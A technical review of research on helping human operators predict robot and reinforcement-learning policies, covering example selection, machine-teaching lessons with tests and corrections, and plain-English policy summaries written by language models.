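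Huang and colleagues expect a viewer who knows the task to notice that a critical state is missing, and to take control if it comes up. Their example is a car whose critical states include a pedestrian on a crosswalk but no pedestrian crossing elsewhere. In the Pong study, though, people largely failed to react to a missing state, even in a very simple game. A summary of ten states also has to omit most of what the policy handles well, so an operator can't tell whether a state is missing because the policy has a blind spot or because the summary had no room for it. The researchers themselves say that the method places a significant mental burden on the user.

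Amir and Amir accept that poorly trained agents may not recognise important states, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents. This would help with an error peculiar to one training run. But if all the agents trained in a simulator where pedestrians never stepped out between parked cars, probably none of them would recognise that situation as important.

### Searching for a specified behaviour

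Selection can instead depend on what the robot does in a rollout, whatever its Q-values. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, ask a person to define the behaviour of interest as a number b, such as the car's closest distance to a pedestrian. The person also supplies p(t), the probability of meeting each situation t where the robot will work. For a robot that always acts the same way in the same situation, the program then draws situations with a probability proportional to

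p(t) × exp(−(b(t) − b\*)² / 2σ²)

where b(t) is the robot's behaviour in situation t, b\* is the target value and σ sets how close to the target the behaviour has to be. The first factor favours common situations, and the second favours those that produce the behaviour.

To draw the sample, the program starts from a random situation, changes it slightly and runs the robot in the new situation. The program always moves to the new situation if it scores higher on the formula than the current one, and moves half the time if it scores half as high. The situations it passes through form the sample, and a few thousand steps are typically enough.

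Sometimes the tester has no target value and wants as much of a behaviour as possible, such as the jerkiest motion. The program then calculates how many standard deviations b lies above its average, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and sets the target to 1.

A simpler method would be to run thousands of simulations and keep the most extreme. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a car that swerves most for farm animals and somewhat less for pedestrians. Given enough simulations, the top clips would all show farm animals, even if the car would only drive in New York. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a farm animal appears on one trip in 10,000 and has a second factor of 1, while a pedestrian steps out on one trip in 20 and has a second factor of 0.2. Multiplying each frequency by its factor gives scores of 0.0001 and 0.01, so the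 sample would contain a hundred pedestrians for every farm animal.

The researchers applied the method to a simulated robot that had learned from demonstrations to cross an arena full of obstacles. When they searched for its straightest routes, they found that it mostly passed obstacles on the left and drove very close to them, which would be useful for anyone working in the same space to know. The left-hand bias came from chance in the data or training, while the robot drove close to obstacles because the smoothed paths in the demonstrations did too.

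The approach began with *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), which used it to find images that a classifier labels with a chosen level of confidence. One image showed only cubes and cylinders, but the classifier labelled it as containing a sphere with 97.1% confidence. Removing a small red cylinder reduced that confidence to 0.1%. The ordinary test images included few such confident mistakes, and most of those were errors in the labels.

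A *RoCUS* search for close passes to pedestrians could find the invented car's blind spot whatever the car's Q-values were, provided that p(t) included people between parked cars. The tester therefore has to foresee which behaviours matter and what the site may contain. A written list of operators' questions is a good source of behaviours, because a question such as "does the arm swing out while someone is behind the robot?" is easy to turn into a number. The search also needs a simulator or a task that is easy to repeat on the real robot. The *RoCUS* experiments examined what the search finds, but did not test whether seeing the results helps people predict the robot's behaviour.

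### Starting from unusual places

A competent policy tends to repeat the same successful routes, so ordinary rollouts may never reach the states where it would fail. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, deliberately take the agent off its usual route in four steps:

1. Run the policy in its training environment and pause at a random moment.
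2. Let a second, exploratory policy control the agent for a fixed number of steps, to bring it somewhere it does not normally go.
3. Return control to the original policy.
4. Show the viewer what it does from there.

Here the agent gets to each new starting point through its own possible moves, so the viewer sees only states the agent could really reach. Placing the agent in arbitrary states would be simpler, but many of those states could never occur.

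The researchers tested the method with an agent that had learned to reach a goal from one room of a four-room grid but usually failed when it started in a different room. Participants watched ten clips, then saw the agent in the unfamiliar room and had to pick which of three videos showed what it really did next. In a second task, other participants predicted whether an agent would succeed from various starting points.

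| Clips shown | Correct video | Correct forecast of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random rollouts | 4% | 63% |
| Critical states (lowest entropy) | 15% | 64% |
| Unusual starting points | 36% | 69% |

The improvement in the first task was significant, but guessing would have scored 33%. The other two groups did far worse than guessing because their clips never showed the agent in the unfamiliar room. One of the wrong videos showed an agent that always succeeds, and Frost and colleagues noticed that people tended to assume an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. People who saw clips from unusual starting points seem to have dropped that assumption without learning what the agent would do instead. The first task had only ten people per group, and the differences in the second task were not significant.

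The method also has practical limits. The researchers could program the exploratory policy by hand because the grid was simple, but a real robot would probably need a learned one. Unusual starting points help little if the whole deployment site differs from the training environment, for example because all the floors are slippery.

Watkins, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining robot policies*, combine the two approaches. They recommend showing critical states when there are too many states to watch, and exploratory states when the robot will work in conditions different from those it was trained in. The site manager whose robot was trained in another warehouse needs to see exploratory states.

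### How viewers generalise from examples

Viewers still have to generalize from the clips to new situations, however well the clips are chosen. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Isaac Lage and colleagues compare two ways viewers may do this. They may look for the most similar example and expect the same action, which resembles imitation learning, or they may infer the agent's goal from the examples and work out how it would pursue that goal.

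If M is a model of how the viewer generalises, the best summary is the set T of k examples that maximises

ρ(π̂(T, M), π)

where π̂(T, M) is the policy that such a viewer would reconstruct from the examples, π is the real policy and ρ measures how similar the two are. In simulations, it was very important to use the right model. On the questions later given to people, simulated viewers predicted 67% to 100% of actions correctly from summaries designed for their way of generalising, and 11% to 33% from the other kind.

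The difference was much smaller with real people. The 147 participants each saw a summary and then predicted nine further actions. Some of them predicted an agent that chose drugs for simulated HIV patients from six blood measurements, with the medical terms disguised. They averaged 45% correct with the summary designed for matching by similarity and 33% with the one designed for inferring goals, a difference of about one answer in nine. Guessing would give 25%. When asked how they had decided, 78% described looking for similar cases.

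The other participants predicted the behaviour of an agent that moved around a grid of coloured squares. The type of summary made no difference to their accuracy (38% and 37%), but their way of reasoning did. Those who described inferring a goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described matching by similarity. Lage and colleagues suspect that people rely on similarity when a task is unfamiliar. If so, a new picker may need examples close to the situations they will face in the aisle, while an experienced supervisor could learn more from a few clips that show the robot's goal.

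Later work includes *PPS*, in which Qian, Huang and Unhelkar personalise the selection of examples for each user. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) points out that the entropy and Q-value rules ignore what the viewer already believes, and its method chooses demonstrations using an estimate of those beliefs. A picker who knows that the warehouse robot stops for people in front of it would learn nothing from another clip of it stopping. None of these methods corrects the viewer's wrong guesses, but ordered lessons with feedback are meant to do so.

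### Selecting examples for VLAs

The Q-value rules do not transfer directly to most VLAs, because none of the policies that *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) reviews learned to estimate reward. The entropy rule could work for a VLA that gives probabilities for its actions, but low entropy might not mean that the choice of action matters. If everybody who recorded demonstrations picked up the cup with their right hand, the policy's entropy would be low when it reached for the cup, even if either hand would work.

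Two methods from 2026 use observed failures to guide which examples are selected. One of them, *FATE-VLA*, is based on the observation that failures are often rare and clustered in particular kinds of scene. It combines a search for varied scenes with a model that predicts which ones will make the robot fail. In tests on four VLAs, it found substantially more failures, and more varied ones, than random selection or a search for variety alone.

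*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) keeps the instruction fixed and varies the scene. A search program proposes object positions, backgrounds, lighting and camera angles, and repairs any scene in which the task no longer makes sense. It then runs the VLA several times in each scene to estimate the failure rate. Like HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, it compares each new scene with similar ones in its archive, and it rewards the search if the new scene has a higher failure rate. Similarity depends on the VLA's internal activity, so the archive could treat two scenes as the same if the policy does not distinguish them. The measured failure rate, however, does not depend on how confident the policy was.

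The examples should include different starting poses for the robot. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) reports that a humanoid's initial pose can influence both its path to an object and which hand it uses. Somebody standing beside the robot needs to know this even if the robot succeeds either way, and a search for failures alone would miss these differences. *InterPReT* (2026), a system that lets people without technical training teach an agent, simply lets users start a rollout from any configuration they choose. Users can then check a specific worry directly, but only one they have already thought of.

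Engineers can use an archive of failures alone to decide what to fix, but operators also need examples of success, or they may stop relying on the robot in situations it handles well. The archive also does not show how often each scene occurs at a particular site. A VLA that fails under coloured stage lighting may be suitable for a warehouse, so whoever picks clips for the warehouse staff should weight failures by how likely they are there, as *RoCUS* does.

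## Teaching the operator with demonstrations and tests

A program can teach an operator by showing clips of the robot in a chosen order, asking questions and correcting wrong answers. Much of the research on such lessons belongs to machine teaching, in which a teacher looks for the smallest set of examples that will teach a particular learner something the teacher already knows. Here the program teaches the operator the reward that the robot's policy maximises.

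The reward is worth teaching because it carries over to new places. A delivery robot takes a different route on every site, but it can choose all of them by the same trade-off between avoiding mud and keeping the route short. An operator who understands this trade-off can work out the robot's route on a site they have never seen.

Most of this research assumes that the reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

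Each φ is the number of times something happens, such as the robot crossing a muddy tile, and its weight w is the reward for each time, negative if it is a penalty. The person knows what the robot counts and has to learn only the weights.

Inverse reinforcement learning runs in the opposite direction from ordinary reinforcement learning. It starts from behaviour, assumes that it is the best available, and works back to the rewards that would make it so. Engineers often use it to infer what people want from what they do. Machine teaching swaps the roles and uses it as a model of how a person learns from watching a robot. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* states the teacher's problem as

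minimise effort(D), subject to π\*(r(D)) = π\*(r\*)

where D is the set of demonstrations, r\* is the robot's real reward, r(D) is the reward that the learner infers, and π\*(r) is the best policy for a reward r. The learner can have the weights slightly wrong, as long as they lead to the right behaviour. To solve the problem, the program needs both the robot's reward and a model of the learner.

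### Working out the price of mud

In an invented example, each step costs a delivery robot 1, and each mud tile it crosses costs an extra m. The operator knows this but does not know m. They watch two demonstrations:

| Choice | What the robot does | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross one mud tile, or take 2 extra steps | Goes round | m is at least 2 |
| Cross one mud tile, or take 4 extra steps | Crosses | m is at most 4 |

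On a new site, the robot can either cross two mud tiles or take six extra steps. The penalty for crossing is 2m, which could be anything from 4 to 8, so the operator still can't tell what the robot will do. It will cross if m is below 3 and go round if m is above 3. A third demonstration, of exactly this choice, would show which it does. If the robot goes round, m is between 3 and 4.

The same reasoning works for any number of features. Each demonstration shows that the robot's route is worth at least as much as some alternative:

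w · (feature counts of the robot's route − feature counts of the alternative) ≥ 0

In the first demonstration, the robot's route has one fewer mud tile and two more steps than the alternative, so −w_mud + 2w_step ≥ 0. Setting w_step to −1 and w_mud to −m gives m ≥ 2 again. On a graph with one weight on each axis, the weights that satisfy the inequality lie on one side of a straight line, in a region called a half-space. Only the weights that lie in every half-space remain possible.

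Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the robot's choices, so the learner can infer only the ratios between the weights from demonstrations. The example can therefore fix the penalty for a step at 1. With a third feature, such as recharging the battery, the possible weights form the surface of a sphere, and each informative demonstration rules out part of it. The remaining area measures how much the learner still has to find out.

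Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the fewest demonstrations that pin down a reward this way. They treated this as a set cover problem, where the goal is to choose the fewest sets that together contain every item. Here the items are half-spaces, and each set contains the half-spaces that one demonstration supplies.

Suppose the true value of m is 3.3. The robot goes around two mud tiles if the detour takes six steps (so m is at least 3) but crosses them if it takes seven (so m is at most 3.5). These two demonstrations leave a narrower range for m than the three above, so they teach a program more. But a person would see the robot avoid two muddy tiles and then drive through two muddy tiles, and would have to count the steps to find out why.

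### People need more than the minimum

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, compared several models of the learner in simulated highway driving. A learner who reasoned perfectly needed only one example to identify the car's reward, because every other candidate reward would have produced at least a slightly different path. People don't notice such small differences. The best of the other models assumed that a person rules out a reward only if it would have led to a visibly different path. Participants were significantly better at picking the car's real path out of four after seeing examples chosen with this model than after seeing the single example chosen for the perfect reasoner.

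However, the chosen examples did not significantly beat eight random ones, because people who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it always merged in front. They did worse on merges behind another car than people who had seen no merging at all. When the researchers chose examples that covered every type of manoeuvre, these beat random examples, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049, without a correction for the number of comparisons). An operator's lesson on mud should therefore include both a detour and a crossing, even where one would be enough in theory.

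Michael Lee, Henny Admoni and Reid Simmons at Carnegie Mellon University have studied the problem most persistently, using small grid games. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), 54 people watched two or three demonstrations of each game, then traced the route they expected on new maps. Those who saw the demonstrations that were most informative in theory got 61% of the routes right, compared with 67% for those who saw the least informative. The difference was not statistically significant, but people also rated the theoretically most informative demonstrations as the least informative.

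A second experiment gave 108 people five demonstrations per game. Ordering them from easy to hard worked no better than the reverse. The maps' appearance mattered more: people got 45% of the hardest tests right when the program chose uncluttered maps, each similar to the one before, and 31% when it chose cluttered maps, each different from the one before. No group in either experiment reached 50% on those tests.

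One reason is that the program measured how informative a route was by comparing it with the wrong alternatives, routes that differed by one wrong action and were otherwise perfect. Few people would expect such a route. Somebody who has just seen the robot go round a mud tile is more likely to expect it to go round the next one too, even if that adds four steps. Seeing it cross would therefore teach them a good deal, but would teach nothing to somebody who already thought mud carried only a small penalty.

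The program in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) chooses demonstrations based on what the person might already expect. It draws several sets of weights that the person might believe, works out the route they would expect under each, and picks the demonstration that rules out the most. In a study with 216 people, this raised the share of correct answers on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83%. Overall there was no significant difference, and people found the lessons took more effort. Lee and colleagues suspected that the first few demonstrations were too surprising to absorb. The program could not detect this, because it tested people only after the lesson.

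### A lesson that responds to mistakes

Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, moved the tests into the lesson. For each trade-off, the program goes through the same loop:

1. Show demonstrations of the trade-off.
2. Ask the person to predict the robot's route on a new map that looks different and contains distractions.
3. If they get it wrong, show the correct route beside theirs.
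4. Show a visually simpler demonstration of the point they missed, and test them again.
5. If they still get it wrong, keep giving tests and corrections until they get one right.

Throughout, the program uses a particle filter to estimate what the person believes. Each particle is one possible belief about the weights, with a probability that the person holds it. A demonstration or a test answer splits the particles into those that are consistent with it and those that aren't. The consistent particles all count equally, while the others lose probability exponentially with their distance from the dividing line.

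For example, an invented learner may believe that m is 1, 3 or 5. In this version, the program cuts the probability of an inconsistent belief to a fifth for each unit of distance from the line, then rescales the three probabilities to add up to 100%.

| Event | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Sees the robot take 2 extra steps to avoid mud (m ≥ 2) | 9% | 45% | 45% |
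| Sees it cross mud to save 4 steps (m ≤ 4) | 14% | 71% | 14% |
| Wrongly predicts that it will cross mud to save 2 steps (m ≤ 2) | 50% | 50% | under 1% |
| Sees the correct answer (m ≥ 2) | 17% | 83% | under 1% |

The estimate is split evenly after the wrong prediction because the answer doesn't show whether the learner misunderstood the first demonstration or just slipped. The older method would have discarded m = 1 after the first demonstration and m = 5 after the second, so the wrong answer would have contradicted the only belief left. The real program also restarts the estimate if an answer conflicts too strongly with it.

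### What the 43% measures

To score the answers, Lee and colleagues used regret, the reward lost by the path a person predicted, compared with the robot's best path:

regret = R(best path) − R(predicted path)

If m is 3.3 and a two-step detour avoids the mud, the best path has a penalty 2 higher than a dry straight line would. A person who predicts that the robot will cross the mud has chosen a path with a penalty 3.3 higher than the dry line, so their regret is 1.3. Regret is zero for a correct prediction and smaller for a near miss than for a serious error.

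The researchers recruited 206 people online and analysed data from 68 in each of three groups. Everyone learned two games. In one, a robot delivers a package past mud and recharging stations. In the harder one, the robot can fetch a skateboard that lowers the penalty for every later step, so the best route depends on how far away the skateboard is and how far the robot must travel after fetching it. Coloured shapes replaced the mud and the skateboard so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew.

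| Lesson | Mean regret | Mean regret, skateboard game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations chosen in advance | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| The same, with tests and corrections | 0.29 | – |
| Full loop, with extra demonstrations and tests | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The full loop had 43% lower regret than the demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). That baseline, the 2022 teaching method, was fairly demanding, and the researchers matched the median number of demonstrations and tests across the groups. The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tests rather than the extra demonstrations. Most of the gain was in the skateboard game.

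In *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, the thesis that includes this study, Lee (2024) also marked each predicted path simply as right or wrong, and the groups did not differ significantly. The loop lowered average regret, but there is no clear evidence that it made more of people's predictions correct. On Lee's scale, each wasted step in the delivery game adds about 0.21 to regret. Regret in that game averaged 0.18 per prediction, a little less than one wasted step, but the average includes correct predictions, which have no regret. A single mistake could add much more. For example, Lee describes a wrong mud crossing equivalent to about three wasted steps.

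Like a Q-value, regret does not show which way the robot goes. If two equally good routes pass on opposite sides of a worker, predicting the wrong one still gives zero regret.

Another choice is whether to divide regret by the reward of the best path, as Sanneman and Shah (2021) do in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*. In Lee's example, a person wrongly crosses mud on a short route and on a long one. Regret is 0.64 both times, but dividing it gives 0.60 on the short route and 0.43 on the long one. Lee used undivided regret to measure learning, so that the same misunderstanding would count equally wherever it occurred. The significant findings were the same with either version.

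People in all three groups rated their own understanding about the same, so those who got the full loop did not feel that they had learned more. In the skateboard game, the group that got tests without extra demonstrations found the lesson harder to use than the group that got no tests. One participant in the full loop wrote, "Each time I thought I understood the best strategy I was proved wrong." It is much better for an operator to be proved wrong in a lesson than while working in an aisle, but a company that judges its training by satisfaction surveys might drop the tests.

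### Stating the weights directly

With a single trade-off, an engineer could just tell the operator that a mud tile is worth a little over three steps, and a demonstration probably couldn't improve on that. Weights are harder to use when there are several features, because the operator has to turn a list of numbers into a route. Lee's thesis reports that people struggled to predict the robot's behaviour from the weights alone, even though the numbers stayed on the screen.

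Lee also describes a later experiment by Sanneman and Shah that had the opposite result. In their two test environments, people understood the reward best when they saw the weights directly. But that experiment compared the weights with HIGHLIGHTS clips, which are not designed to teach a reward, and it used different tasks. Until someone compares the methods on an operator's actual job, it seems sensible to state simple trade-offs directly and use demonstrations for complicated ones.

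After the 2024 lessons, Lee asked participants to guess the weights themselves. Even in the full-loop group, 28 of 68 people got the signs wrong for the delivery game, which would mean, for instance, treating a penalty as a reward, though some may have written penalties as positive numbers. Lee takes this as a sign that people do not carry out inverse reinforcement learning as the program models it, although many evidently predict routes reasonably well without it.

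### Errors, explanations and memory

An operator has to remember the lesson on the next shift, but the studies above tested people immediately after teaching them. Rithika Narayan's thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (finished in May 2025 and posted online in August 2026), added a second test 24 to 36 hours later. It also tried having people explain their reasoning and correct somebody else's mistakes, two techniques that often help mathematics pupils remember more.

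Thirty-nine people learned the delivery and skateboard games from the same fixed series of demonstrations and tests. The control group predicted the robot's route in each test. A second group also explained their predictions in writing. A third group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the right one. The wrong routes were common mistakes made by earlier participants in Lee's data. Thirty people returned for the delayed test.

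The results supported none of the study's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in correct answers, regret, perceived learning or effort, or in how their performance changed by the next day. The abstract's claim that the findings suggest better retention rests on the group averages, which improved slightly overnight for the two experimental groups and worsened for the control group. With 8 to 12 people per group at the delayed test, these changes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for correct answers and 0.23 for regret). Five of the 13 people who had to explain their predictions did not return, compared with two of the 14 controls, so those who returned may not have been typical. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40.

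The written explanations were more informative than the scores. Two coders sorted 363 of them by type of reasoning. Of the 25 people who had to write explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and costs, for example that a detour to a coloured tile was too long to be worth it. Only two mostly copied what they had seen. The 15 who reasoned about rewards and costs also predicted better than most of the others, although each of the other categories had only one to four people.

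This supports inverse reinforcement learning as a rough model of the learner, at least in games like these. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in voluntary comments in 2021, but warned that their tutorials might have encouraged it by telling people which features earned rewards. In Lage and colleagues' simulated HIV task, where the situation was unfamiliar, most people looked for similar cases instead.

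### Teaching a whole shift

A warehouse would probably want to train several pickers at once. *Understanding Robot Minds* (Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) extended the particle filter to groups who all watch the same demonstrations. The program can plan the lesson around individual members, what all of them believe, or what at least one of them believes. Planning around the group made lesson length vary less between groups of different ability. Planning around individuals left members with more even knowledge, which suited groups of only beginners.

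All the learners were simulated, and they updated their beliefs in much the same way as the teaching program assumed. The comparison can help a designer choose between strategies, but it provides no evidence that either works on people. It also leaves out how people in real groups explain things to each other.

### When the assumptions fail

The lessons depend on the operator knowing everything that the robot's reward counts. In the drilling cell, an operator who has never thought about the warning lamp would watch Policy B slow down and conclude that its reward heavily penalizes getting close to people. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) raises the related problem that a person and a robot may perceive the world differently because their senses differ. A tile that looks muddy to the operator may appear dry in the robot's camera image.

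The reward may not be a simple sum either. Suppose the delivery robot's wheels clog on a second mud tile in a row. The robot crosses one tile to save four steps, so m is at most 4, but takes nine extra steps to avoid two adjacent tiles, so m is at least 4.5. No single value of m fits both choices. Engineers could check for this before teaching anyone, by collecting a few hundred of the robot's choices and testing whether any set of weights explains nearly all of them. If none does, the lesson would teach a reward that the robot does not follow.

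For an operator, the most worrying assumption is that the policy is optimal. A trained policy makes mistakes, and a lesson about its reward describes what it would do without them. Suppose m is 3.3 and the robot should take two extra steps to avoid a tile, but it drives through the tile because of a gap in its training. An operator who correctly predicts the crossing has a regret of 1.3, while one who wrongly predicts the detour has zero regret. For a real robot, the score should compare the prediction with a rollout of the policy, and the lesson should include the places where the policy acts suboptimally under its own reward.

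Finally, the tasks are very small. The two games in the 2024 study had 10 and 24 squares, and every action had a predictable result. In the 2021 delivery game, the program could compare all 25,600 possible demonstrations, which would be impossible for a robot arm with a camera. The driving task is closer to what a real machine would face, but it had a hand-written reward and only one other car. Lee and colleagues point out that a real policy may depend on many parameters, while people can reason about only around four variables at once. They suggest teaching a simpler approximation of the policy, which would then need to be checked for how closely it matches the original.

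### Policies trained by imitation

A policy trained on human demonstrations, as most VLAs are, has no reward weights for the program to teach. Engineers could run inverse reinforcement learning on the policy's own rollouts and teach the resulting weights. But those weights would be a policy summary like any other, and they would describe the policy only to the extent that it acts as if it were pursuing a goal.

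Knowing a robot's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour. In the simulations of *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026), every demonstration completed the task, but differences in the path, the angle of contact or the timing lowered the trained robot's success rate by 70 percentage points on average. Somebody who watched those demonstrations would have inferred the goal correctly every time and still not known which of the resulting robots would succeed. To predict that, they needed to know how each policy handled the details of the movement, which a reward for finishing the task does not describe.

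The same lesson format can work without a reward, however. A trainer could show a picker three recordings of the warehouse robot with its arm inside a shelf, stop a fourth just before the arm moves, and ask what happens next. The rest of the recording shows the correct answer, even when the robot makes a mistake. If the picker predicted wrongly, the trainer would show another recording of the same kind of situation. Without a reward, there is no guarantee that a few demonstrations determine all the rest, so the lesson would have to cover each important type of situation directly. The studies above do not test this version.

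*Training Humans to Teach Robots* provides some evidence that the effects of training can last. In its controlled study of 20 novices, some participants learned to give better demonstrations using augmented-reality guidance based on how robots performed after training, while others received no training. Two months later, the trained participants had had no refresher, but robots that learned from them still succeeded more often on new tasks than robots taught by the untrained group, by 24 percentage points when avoiding obstacles and 39 when handling unfamiliar fruit. However, these participants had learned to teach a robot, which is a different skill from predicting its behaviour.

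## Written summaries produced by language models

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, can turn a log of the robot's behaviour into a page of plain English. An operator can read the page in a few minutes, which takes less working time than a lesson. Hayes and Shah's system could only fill in a sentence template with predicates that a programmer had supplied, but a language model can describe habits that nobody thought to write a predicate for, such as following the right-hand wall. It can also describe habits that the robot does not have, and these descriptions can be as fluent as the accurate ones.

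### From 50 episodes to one summary

*From Actions to Words* presents a method called SySLLM, which needs no access to the policy's internal workings. Its main tests used small grid games. In one of them, an agent has 70 steps to find a key and open a door. The method has five steps:

1. Run the agent for 50 episodes, each of them one attempt at the task.
2. Caption every step. A program with hand-written rules turns what the agent observes into a description of the objects in view and their distances, and turns each action into a phrase such as "turn left".
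3. Log the captions with the episode number, the step number and the reward so far.
4. Give the log to a language model (GPT-4 Turbo in these tests), with a description of the task and a request for recurring patterns, responses to obstacles, signs of randomness and figures such as success rates.
5. Generate ten summaries and keep one.

To choose among the ten, a second model converts each summary into a vector eᵢ, a long list of numbers that is close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. The program averages the ten vectors,

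c = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e₁₀) / 10

and ranks the summaries by their distance from c. It keeps the fifth closest, because the closest summaries tend to be too general and the most distant ones dwell on particular cases. This step selects a typical summary, which is not necessarily an accurate one. If nine of the ten contain the same mistake, so in effect does the average.

Long logs need an extra summarising step. For Crafter, a game that resembles Minecraft, the researchers logged only five episodes per agent. The model summarised each episode separately and then combined the five summaries.

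The summaries reflected real differences between agents. One agent trained on the door task could see everything in front of it, while another could see only a three-by-three patch of squares. The second agent's summary correctly described it as reacting only to nearby objects.

### What the experts could check

Six experts, all graduate students who work on reinforcement learning, watched about two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. On average, the SySLLM summaries contained 84% of the points that the experts made, counting a partial match as half. The experts then judged the points in the SySLLM summaries that they had not made themselves. By the same scoring, 84% of all the points in the SySLLM summaries were correct.

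The second figure also served as a check for hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. *From Actions to Words* calls them rare and gives the example of a statement that an agent "frequently checks for walls". Every expert who judged that statement rejected it.

However, two minutes of video can show only whether a statement fits those two minutes. The one full summary in the paper, for the agent with the wide view, has mistakes that experts could easily have missed. It refers to 70 episodes, but the researchers logged 50, and the prompt gives 70 as the limit on steps. The model also wrote that the agent has a "limited perception range" and so has to approach distant objects to detect them, but this agent could see every square ahead of it. The researchers had prompted the model to work out the agent's field of vision and mentioned that it might be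 partial.

The omission of failures is more serious. Agents of this type failed to open the door in 7% of 500 test episodes. At that rate, the chance that 50 episodes would include no failures is about 3% (0.93⁵⁰), yet the summary describes no failed attempt. The only hint of failure is the phrase "when successful" in a sentence about the number of steps. An operator who read the summary would not learn when the agent fails, though they would get a good idea of how it succeeds.

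### Preferring a summary and using it

The same paper compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS clips in a study of 192 people. In the first task, participants watched two minutes of an agent acting, then rated a written summary and a video summary of it. The written summary scored higher on every measure, including clarity, completeness and usefulness, and 75.5% of participants preferred it.

In the second task, people received either written or video summaries of three agents, one of which acted at random. For each summary, they had to pick the matching agent from three short videos. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly on any of the three questions, though people with the written summary were significantly more confident on the question about the short-sighted agent.

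Some comments suggest why people liked the text. One participant thought it revealed the "code that the agent is using", such as a rule to always turn right at a wall, but the language model had seen only captions of what the agent did, not its code. Others valued the text for explaining why the agent acted as it did, but the captions did not record the agent's reasons either.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries written by language models can seem more useful than they are. The study sought to describe how a language-model agent's play changed as it learned the negotiation game Diplomacy. Three developers of the game environment rated 54 descriptions from three methods, and the 14 that came from language-model summaries got the highest average ratings for helpfulness and clarity. But only three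 of the 14 counted as useful when other language models had to tell early excerpts of play from late ones. In a test with people, one of six descriptions improved accuracy. Yan and colleagues note that the excerpts were short, which puts statements about long-term strategy at a disadvantage. Even so, a company should not rely on experts' ratings of helpfulness and clarity to choose summaries for its operators.

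### Fitting a simpler model first

Summaries can stay closer to the policy if another program finds the rules before the language model writes anything. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains a decision tree to copy the agent. The training data include situations the tree gets into when it is in control, so that it learns to copy the policy there too. This requires running the policy in those situations, so a log alone is not enough.

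To explain an action, the program follows the tree from its root to the branch that produced the action. It then gives the language model the tests on that path, a description of the task and some examples. If the path shows that the agent checked for unexplored rooms but never for rubble, the model can infer that the agent is exploring.

The researchers tried this in a simulated rescue, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. They wrote the agents' policies by hand, so they knew the right explanations. Some agents dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them ("Rescue"), while others explored every room first ("Search"). The most revealing situations were ambiguous ones, where both kinds of agent would take the same action now but different actions next. A domain expert checked 20 explanations for each combination:

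| Information given to the language model | Strategy correct, Rescue agents | Strategy correct, Search agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path through the decision tree | 90% | 90% |
| Recorded states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Neither | 70% | 0% |

Without the tree, the model's explanations described what a sensible rescuer would do, regardless of what the agent actually did. Adding recorded behaviour did not correct this, so methods that give a model only captions, as SySLLM does, may have the same problem. However, SySLLM supplies far more captions, and its summary of the random agent did describe the behaviour as unstructured.

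In a study with 29 people, the odds of predicting the agent's next move correctly were about four times higher with the tree-based explanations than with none, and 14 times higher than with explanations based on recorded states and actions. This suggests that the explanations based on states and actions were worse than no explanation. A plain printout of the tree's path also did much worse than the language model's version of it, so the wording mattered as well as the facts. The tree-based explanations were not significantly less helpful for prediction than a human expert's.

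People could not reliably identify the hallucinations in any of these texts. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of a different agent. An operator who checks a summary for false statements may well do no better.

Each of these explanations covers a single action, so they are not policy summaries. The same steps could produce a summary if the language model were given the whole tree instead of one path. But a tree can misrepresent the policy, and then the text will too. Zhang and colleagues' version also needs inputs such as "rubble in room 3" and cannot work directly from camera images.

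### Writing the description along with the policy

*InterPReT* has a language model design the policy rather than describe a finished network. The user gives instructions such as "slow down before turns". The model lists the relevant quantities, describes in English how they should affect the robot's actions, plans the connections between them and writes the program. Training on the user's demonstrations then sets the weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each quantity counts. The user reads the English description as a summary of the policy.

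In one study, 34 people taught an agent to drive a simulated racing car, and half of them used this system. One user read in a summary that the agent aims for a speed of 25 when a sharp corner is close and 85 when none is near. The summary referred to the sharpness of a corner by its variable name, "border". The user then wrote an instruction to accelerate fully whenever "border" was below 0.4, and the new program contained that exact threshold. A user could not control a separately trained neural network this way from a summary of it, because the network has no variable called "border".

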